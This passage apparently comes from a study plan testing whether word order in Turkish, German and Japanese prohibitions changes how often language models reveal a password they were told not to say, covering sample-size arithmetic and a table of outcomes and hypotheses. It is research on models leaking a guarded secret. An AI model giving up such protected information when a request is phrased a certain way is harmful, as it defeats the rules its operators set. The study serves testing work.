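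The prompts must also differ substantially from one another. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages. Because translations of the same question weren't independent, the true standard error was 1.88 times what a simple calculation gave, and the 2,500 items provided about as much information as 700 independent ones. Likewise, 1,470 slight variations on one password request would amount to far too few independent prompts. Sampling several replies to each prompt helps only by reducing the effect of randomness in the model's answers.

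Comparing the Turkish prohibitions with the affirmative commands means subtracting one estimated difference from another, so detecting a 3-point gap would require roughly twice as many pairs of each kind, or about 2,940.

A study of this size could also give a useful negative result. If 1,470 pairs showed no difference, the 95% margin of error would be about 2 points either way, which would rule out a 3-point effect for that model and those wordings.

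### What each result would suggest

| Result | Hypothesis it would favour |
|---|---|
| *Söyleme şifreyi* works better than *şifreyi söyleme*, and the affirmative pair shows a smaller gain or none | A late negation weakens a prohibition |
| Both Turkish pairs gain equally when the verb comes first | A late verb weakens any instruction |
| Both Turkish pairs do better when the verb comes last | Models follow familiar wording better, or a verb closer to the reply helps |
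| The German *dass* version does worse, but moving *niemals* makes no difference | A late verb matters and a late negation doesn't |
| Early *kesshite* works better than late *kesshite*, while the position of *zettai ni* makes no difference | Early notice of a negation helps |
| *Kesshite* and *zettai ni* help equally in either position | Emphasis helps, whatever the word order |
| Models trained on late-verb text do worse in both English and Japanese | Late verbs are harder for this kind of model |
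| Models trained on the altered order do worse in both English and Japanese | Errors in the altered text, or a mixture of head-initial and head-final order, cause the problem |
| Precise tests within languages and with matched training find almost no effect, but Turkish still scores below English | Training data or other differences between the languages cause the gap |
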